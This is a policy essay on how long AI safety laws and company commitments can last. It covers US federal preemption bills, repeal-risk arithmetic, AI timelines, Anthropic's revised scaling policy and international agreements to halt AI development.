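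A discussion draft in Congress would require companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Licensed auditors would check them every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

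The duties and the freeze on state laws would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives this term for the duties, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives it for the freeze.

This design avoids one weakness of ordinary sunset clauses. When the assault weapons ban came up for renewal, its opponents only had to wait for it to expire. Here a lapse would end both the duties that safety advocates want and the freeze on state laws that companies want. If Congress deadlocked, states could legislate again, and California could probably go back to enforcing its law, since preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it.

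In 2029, however, a Congress friendly to the industry could renew the freeze and let the duties lapse. The freeze would also take effect immediately, while the Commerce Department was still writing rules and licensing auditors. Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

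Bullock considered the draft's federal rules the best proposed so far, but thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He thought its wording was broader than it looked, and expected courts to strike down any state law that companies could obey only by changing how they train a model, which might include laws protecting children from chatbots. He also feared that Congress would keep its 2026 rules indefinitely while states, which can pass new rules more easily, were barred from doing so. The expiry date partly addresses that concern, but only if Congress lets it take effect.

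The draft's supporters included two large trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the campaigner Sacha Haworth complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

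### What the introduced bill kept

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills. They put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party.

The new bill would override far fewer state laws. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws such as those against fraud. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the intended targets. The word "new" could still lead to litigation, because those laws would already exist when the bill passed.

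The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dropped the expiry dates, so neither the duties on developers nor the bar on state laws would expire. Only emergency orders would lapse. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time, with new findings required for each renewal.

Without an expiry date, a deadlocked Congress could no longer end either half of the bargain by accident. The halves would not be equally secure, however, because the duties depend on officials doing their jobs:

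- The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate. This duty starts a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first such body, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. An administration that licensed nobody could postpone the duty forever.
- The official in charge could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the bill covers, but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law.
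- The Secretary of Commerce would appoint that official, who would have no protection from dismissal.

The bar on state laws would need no official to carry it out, so a hostile administration could neglect the federal duties while states remained unable to fill the gap. It would help that state attorneys general could sue developers who broke the federal rules, but they could not enforce a duty that had never taken effect.

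ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, makes a related objection in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It says that a market for auditors will take years to develop, while the bar on state laws would apply immediately. Most of the other duties on large developers would begin a year after the bill became law, so for that year companies would be free of the state duties the bill targets and not yet subject to most of the federal ones.

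### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer sells the same model in every state and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the information they can use to do so. He argues that conflicting rules hurt small firms most, because they can least afford the lawyers. The CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

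The argument about small firms is weak for the frontier laws because their strictest duties apply only to very large companies. Those laws also conflict little. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so a company that complies with one has already done most of what the others require. The argument is stronger for the hundreds of other state bills on chatbots, hiring and content labels.

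There is also a democratic argument for a federal law. When California regulates how companies train a model, it affects people in Texas, who have no vote in California. A catastrophe would also cross state borders, and even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to protect the public under one clear standard. This argument supports having a federal law more than it supports stopping states from going further. Congress often sets a minimum and lets states exceed it, as it does with the minimum wage.

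### The November revision

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a new version of the federal bill with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the bill does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to judge if, say, a state required more frequent but narrower audits.

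A federal floor would make both federal and state rules more durable. If a later Congress repealed the federal duties, the stronger state laws would still apply, and if a state repealed its law, the federal duties would remain.

It also removes most of what the industry would have gained. Companies that would have accepted audits in exchange for a single set of rules have less reason to support a bill that adds federal duties and leaves the strictest state laws in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

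### The election and the money

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

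The new majority can block any preemption bill for two years, but it will struggle to pass strong federal rules. It is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by Trump, whose term lasts until January 2029. The state laws will probably stay in force, and Congress will probably add little. Executive action and lawsuits can continue in the meantime.

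Technology companies and investors have put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single national standard, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards and opposes broad preemption.

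This money may still have an effect despite the Democratic victory. Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties, and some of its influence may appear only when new members vote on AI bills. The money also means that the preemption campaign can afford to continue after a defeat.

### How much protection many state laws give

Repealing similar laws in several states is harder than repealing a law in one. Suppose three states have similar laws, and each law independently faces a 4% risk of repeal each year, the starting point suggested earlier for a contested safeguard. Each law then has a 66% chance of lasting ten years, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

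If there is also a 5% yearly risk that Congress overrides all three state laws, the chance that at least one is still in force after ten years falls to 58%. Even forty such laws could not raise it above 60%, because that is the chance that Congress does not override them in those ten years.

A single surviving state law is valuable if it requires disclosure, because if California makes a company publish its safety plan, people everywhere can read it. A law like Colorado's, which gives individuals a right to an explanation, protects only the people it covers, and they could not rely on another state's law instead.

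State laws are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because the same administration and trade groups put pressure on all the states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the CCIA asked him to veto it, but Utah's senate gave in to pressure.

The number of state laws may also affect the risk of federal preemption. Each new law gives companies more to gain from preemption, because one victory in Congress would remove them all, though near-copies of California's law add little. Frontier developers probably most want to prevent the stricter laws that states may pass next. But each law also gives more legislators and attorneys general something of their own to defend, and they have influence with their state's members of Congress. So far, this added opposition seems to have outweighed the added incentive for companies, but the campaign for preemption is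 less than two years old.

Supporters of preemption have also reduced their demands, as happened in some of the towns that Gill and colleagues studied. They first sought a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, then a three-year freeze on one kind, and then a permanent bar in three areas. Each new version offered more in return or took less from the states. The November change is different, because it came from a Democrat whose party had just won Congress, and the industry has not accepted it.

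Repeated defeats are therefore weak evidence that the state laws are safe. If each of six independent attempts had only a 10% chance of success, there would be a 47% chance that at least one succeeded. The attempts were neither independent nor equally serious, and the White House framework could not have overridden state laws by itself. But if Congress passed a bar on state AI laws with no expiry date, states would get their powers back only if the House, the president and usually 60 senators agreed.

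## Protecting AI safeguards when the harm may be decades away

An AI safeguard has to last for decades only if the harm it prevents comes late, and forecasters disagree widely about when it will come. Some expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, while others think large effects on society will take decades. If the harm is slow to arrive, the risk of repeal may rise each year, because limits on AI become cheaper to break and the companies they restrict grow richer.

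### Slow and sudden AI risks

Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a sudden event, such as an AI system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such risks "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. In her scenario for 2040, AI propaganda, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 together weaken institutions. The collapse could still be quick, so a safeguard would have to work during the years before it.

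*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI system plotting against them. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments lose a reason to look after people, and voters have less leverage. The paper compares such governments to oil states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on taxing them.

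People could also become dependent on AI in a way that is hard to undo. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose business to companies that don't. Workers may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so after some years few people could do the work even if a new law required it. If a rule keeping humans in charge of a power grid lapsed, the damage might be lasting, much as it is when forest protection lapses. Wealth and power would go to whoever owned the AI systems, or in effect to the systems themselves.

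Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so the approach of advanced AI could cause political conflict that slows or reverses the slide. There is some evidence for this in American politics, where AI was already a major issue for many voters in November 2026. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when governments and companies need people less and can ignore their opposition. If they are right, voters should secure safeguards while they still have leverage, and those safeguards will have to survive after voters have lost some of it.

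### How soon the harm might come

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI developer Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI causes most of the acceleration.

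This group, the AI Futures Project, has moved its forecasts in both directions within a year. At the start of 2026 it expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that point, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's figures. The new evidence may well justify the November change, but a law designed around any one of these dates would have looked badly timed a few months later.

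In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they expect its effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep humans in control. In slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. A language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people then have to learn what to do with it. He stresses that there is a big gap between models and products.

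Both sides could be partly right, because the forecasters are predicting when AI will reach certain capabilities inside a few companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting when it will affect everyone else. If a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, hospitals and courts would not change overnight. But it could quickly develop much stronger systems, which might do harm even if hospitals and courts had not adopted them. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

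If the danger comes in 2027 or 2028, a safeguard's durability hardly matters. A law with a 4% yearly repeal risk has a 92% chance of lasting two years, and a three-year expiry date does little harm. Getting the law into force matters far more, because a delay like the EU's sixteen months for stand-alone high-risk systems could use up the time available. If the effects take decades, legislators have time to test and correct a safeguard, but it has to stay in force through many elections.

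The world could also get through 2027 with powerful AI systems and no catastrophe. A safeguard passed in a hurry would then need to last as long as the systems do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when events take longer.

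### Why the risk of repeal may grow

Wind and solar power have become cheaper, so a country gives up less each year by keeping its climate policy, whereas AI limits become harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. Several early AI rules applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the price of computing halved every three years, for example, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in thirty years. Only a few companies can afford that run today, but thousands of organisations could afford it then, and inspectors would have to watch them all.

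Better methods also lower the cost of training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

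If their business keeps growing, companies subject to AI limits will also have more to spend each year on fighting them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. They add that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that countries without limits may end up with the strongest economies. The researchers therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps.

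There is also no agreed yearly measure of the slow harms. Governments count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and monitoring stations detected the illegal CFC-11 in the air, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is often no outside reference point for how well an economy or a government still serves people. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Governments could start collecting such figures now, but opponents of a safeguard could explain away any of them, for example by pointing out that laws were complicated long before AI. Britain's High Court found the government behind schedule, but a court could hardly do that for AI without an agreed target.

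If the yearly risk of repeal starts at *p* and grows by a fraction *g* each year, a safeguard's chance of surviving *T* years is the product of 1 − *p*(1 + *g*)^(*t* − 1) over every year *t* from 1 to *T*. A risk that starts at 1% and grows by a tenth each year is 1.1% in the second year and almost 16% in the thirtieth.

| Yearly repeal risk | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 30 years |
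| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% throughout | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Starts at 1%, grows by 5% a year | 88% | 72% | 51% |
| Starts at 1%, grows by 10% a year | 85% | 56% | 18% |

The three cases look almost the same after ten years, so a decade without repeal is weak evidence that an AI safeguard is secure. How fast the risk of repeal grows matters more than its starting level. Halving the starting risk in the last row raises the chance of lasting thirty years from 18% to 43%, while halving the growth rate raises it to 51%. Reformers should therefore worry less about the size of the first majority than about whether repeal will become more profitable.

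Nobody has measured how fast this risk grows for AI laws. It might even fall if a law creates groups that want to keep it, such as auditors and companies that have already paid to comply.

### A company promise that lasted 29 months

Some of the first limits on advanced AI were promises by the companies themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger precautions as its models became more dangerous. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need better protection against misuse and theft. If those precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as the original policy is quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

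Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

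Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The company added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to take some of the planned precautions alone. For example, RAND, a research institute, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

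The new policy kept the existing protections and promised regular risk reports. Anthropic would still delay its most capable models if it had a clear lead over every competitor but could not yet make a strong case that the risk was contained. It would also delay them if all its competitors could make such a case and it had not matched their precautions.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its precautions if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent precautions. They also note that the promise gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They fear that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs too, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a commitment nobody would follow.

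The promise was easy to repeal because few people had to agree. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up. A rival's lead can threaten a company's promise in the way a hostile election result threatens a law. Anthropic also changed the policy before its models reached the levels at which the promise would have been most burdensome, much as Colorado rewrote its AI law before any company had to comply. DuPont had accepted limits on CFCs when a treaty was going to bind its rivals too. Williams and Freund similarly argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes collective action is the problem.

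The original policy helped inform the disclosure rules for frontier developers in California, New York and the EU, so part of it survives in laws that Anthropic's board can't repeal.

### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments build up the ability to regulate AI now but avoid heavy rules until they know which ones they need. They think AI could, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and they argue that nobody can yet predict its dangers well enough to write detailed rules. They also expect governments to need years to hire experts and set up secure ways to collect information.

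Their proposals include:

- Developers would report safety test results and security measures to the government. The Biden-era reporting rule, by their account, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.
- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in statute and more money.
- Governments would pay enough to hire leading experts, and could keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies.
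- A regulator would define which models count as "frontier" and update the definition as technology changes.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on protecting AI safeguards, because they think even a 5% chance of helping justifies a measure's cost.

These policies should face less opposition than strict limits because they cost companies little. But a new government can cut an office's budget, and an office that only collects information has few defenders, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed. Experts may also leave if ministers ignore them. The strategy probably suits a danger five to fifteen years away better than one that arrives in 2027, because most of the new capacity would not exist in time.

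The harder problem is that radical optionality postpones the difficult vote. If AI companies grow richer every year, strict rules may be impossible to pass by the time a well-prepared regulator asks for them. One of Winter and Bullock's suggestions would partly solve this. A legislature can pass a rule now but have it take effect only when some event occurs, such as a model passing a test of dangerous ability. Opponents would then have to repeal a law instead of blocking a bill. But nobody benefits from a rule before it applies, and someone has to decide whether the event has occurred, which Anthropic found hard even with full access to its own models.

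Winter and Bullock argue that their proposals deserve support even from people who want stricter rules, because stricter rules are harder to pass. That seems a good reason to support the proposals. The pair's advice to avoid heavy rules for now is more doubtful, because a rare moment of public alarm may be the only chance to pass such rules.

### Laws that work under a hostile government

The Asterisk essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws should keep working after a partial failure, just as an aircraft can still land after losing an engine. It recommends that legislators assume an unfriendly president will one day run the agencies, and give other institutions enough power to carry on.

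The main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a serious danger from AI even if no company has broken a law. An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court. This would prevent a hostile department from blocking complaints by doing nothing, though it could still reject them quickly and with poor reasons.

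The essay also proposes restoring the Office of Technology Assessment so that Congress has its own experts. More ambitiously, it proposes funding a network at the FTC to give technical help to state attorneys general and courts. The network proposal looks weaker since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president can now replace the FTC's commissioners at will. A network based in Congress or run jointly by the states would be safer.

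These arrangements preserve information and access to courts better than they preserve limits on AI. A whistleblower can tell Congress that a model is dangerous, but someone still needs the authority to stop it. Spreading power among institutions also slows good governments, as the author concedes.

### Safeguards that a later government can abuse

A hostile government may also find a safeguard useful. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this danger for AI that governments use in their own decisions. Language models make errors that are hard to predict, so officials use them with written criteria, tests and records, which let courts and auditors check whether a decision followed the law.

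The model has three stages:

1. Legislators set up slow-changing safeguards, such as review bodies and ways to challenge a decision.
2. Agencies under pressure to modernise decide how widely to use AI and how precisely to write down the criteria.
3. A new government inherits the system. With probability *δ* it is autocratic and tries to abuse the system, either openly or under cover of the rules.

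Some government actions are clearly legal, some clearly illegal, and many arguable. The checking system has to sort all of them into "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface". If the boundary is stable, honest overseers can rely on it, but officials can also revise a harmful decision until it passes. A leader who wanted a regulator to harass political opponents once had to persuade many human officials, some of whom might have refused or told the press. An AI system could process the cases in bulk and write a plausible justification for each.

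Peterson concludes that tighter rules can at first reduce abuse and later increase it. Suppose, for illustration, that under loose rules an autocratic successor has a 50% chance of getting away with open abuse and a 10% chance of succeeding by hidden means, for a total of 60%. A first reform cuts the chance of open abuse to 5% but lets insiders learn where the boundary is, so the chance of hidden abuse rises to 30%. The total falls to 35%. A second reform makes the criteria even more uniform. The chance of open abuse is already so low that it falls only to 4%, while the chance of hidden abuse rises to 40%, and the total rises to 44%.

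The result is theoretical, and Peterson wants governments to keep audits and written rules. He wants designs that let overseers see what officials did but make it harder for insiders to test the boundary repeatedly. He also warns that democratic governments may find it hard to dismantle a vulnerable system once agencies depend on it.

Powers over AI companies carry a similar danger. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Winter and Bullock consider this an apparent abuse of powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime, but add that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. A federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September 2026 an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. Winter and Bullock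 left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the risk of abuse.

### The danger of locking in a mistaken rule

Safety rules for AI go out of date quickly. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy published between September 2023 and May 2026, including three in the three months after it removed the pause commitment. If a legislature had entrenched the 2023 version, it might now be enforcing thresholds that the company itself cannot interpret.

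Governments have made such mistakes with other technologies. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American home-taping law that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power prolonged air pollution and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, though that figure depends heavily on how many plants companies would otherwise have built. The EU's AI Act lets regulators update some of its lists, but not its choice to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one and taken on all the duties that follow.

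According to the Substack version of the critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. A legislature could also lock in too little protection, for example by permanently barring state AI laws.

A legislature can reduce the danger by making a duty hard to repeal while leaving the details flexible. For instance, it could entrench the requirement that outsiders test dangerous models but let a regulator update the tests and thresholds. A hostile regulator could still raise the thresholds until the duty applied to nobody. To prevent this, the law could let the regulator lower thresholds on its own but require a vote of the legislature to raise them. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse, letting the regulator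 raise thresholds on its own but requiring a vote of the legislature to lower them.

### Limits that need renewal

Regular renewal votes would let legislators correct mistakes, but they are a poor fit when the risk of repeal grows over time. An AI limit that needs renewing every three years must be renewed ten times in thirty years. If it has a 95% chance of passing each vote, it has a 60% chance of passing all ten. If that chance starts at 95% but falls by two percentage points with each vote as the industry grows, the limit has a 22% chance of passing all ten.

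Expiry dates would be safer if they applied to permissions. A law could ban unlicensed training of models above some limit and make each licence expire after two years. If the regulator were deadlocked, licences would lapse and the ban would stay in force. Companies would then want a working regulator and might lobby for its budget. But a deadlock could also block useful systems, such as AI for medical research.

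The same approach could protect a threshold based on computing power. The threshold could fall by a set percentage each year unless the legislature votes to keep it at its current level. Supporters of the limit would then no longer need to win a vote every time computing became cheaper.

### Agreements to halt or cap AI development

A national limit does not stop developers in other countries. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers intend. They also think China could probably steal the method for training one. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI development is bad policy, and wrote in April 2026 that it had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe.

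A successful halt would turn a sudden risk into a long-term one. Unless the agreement also stopped these trends, computing would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better methods. Each year, a country that left the agreement would then need less time and money to build a dangerous system. The halt would have to last until someone found a way to build such systems safely, which might take three years or fifty.

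A halt would probably require every major AI power to stay in the agreement, since one departure could end it. State disclosure laws are less fragile because one surviving law still protects people everywhere. If an agreement depends on two countries, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaving each year, it has a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. With five such countries, the chance falls to 22%. The countries' decisions would not be independent, however. One departure would tempt the others to leave, but the remaining members would also have strong reasons to keep a wavering country in.

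Arms-control treaties show how much withdrawal terms matter. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but the United States and the Soviet Union could each leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush took the United States out in 2002 without a vote in Congress. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

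The notice period for leaving an AI agreement should be longer than the time a country would need to build a dangerous system. Six months' notice would be of little use if the departing country still had its data centres and could train the system in four months. A longer period helps only if the country respects it. Limits on how many advanced chips each country may hold would give the other countries more time even if one cheated, because that country would first have to obtain the chips.

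A fixed term would let opponents wait for the agreement to expire, as they did with the American assault weapons ban. A permanent halt could keep useful AI from people long after the danger had passed. The members could instead set a cap with no end date and raise it by broad agreement as the evidence on safety improved, much as members of the ozone treaty adjust its limits. They would first have to agree on what counts as evidence that a system is safe. Anthropic struggled to judge that for its own models, and rival governments would have far less reason to trust one another's tests.
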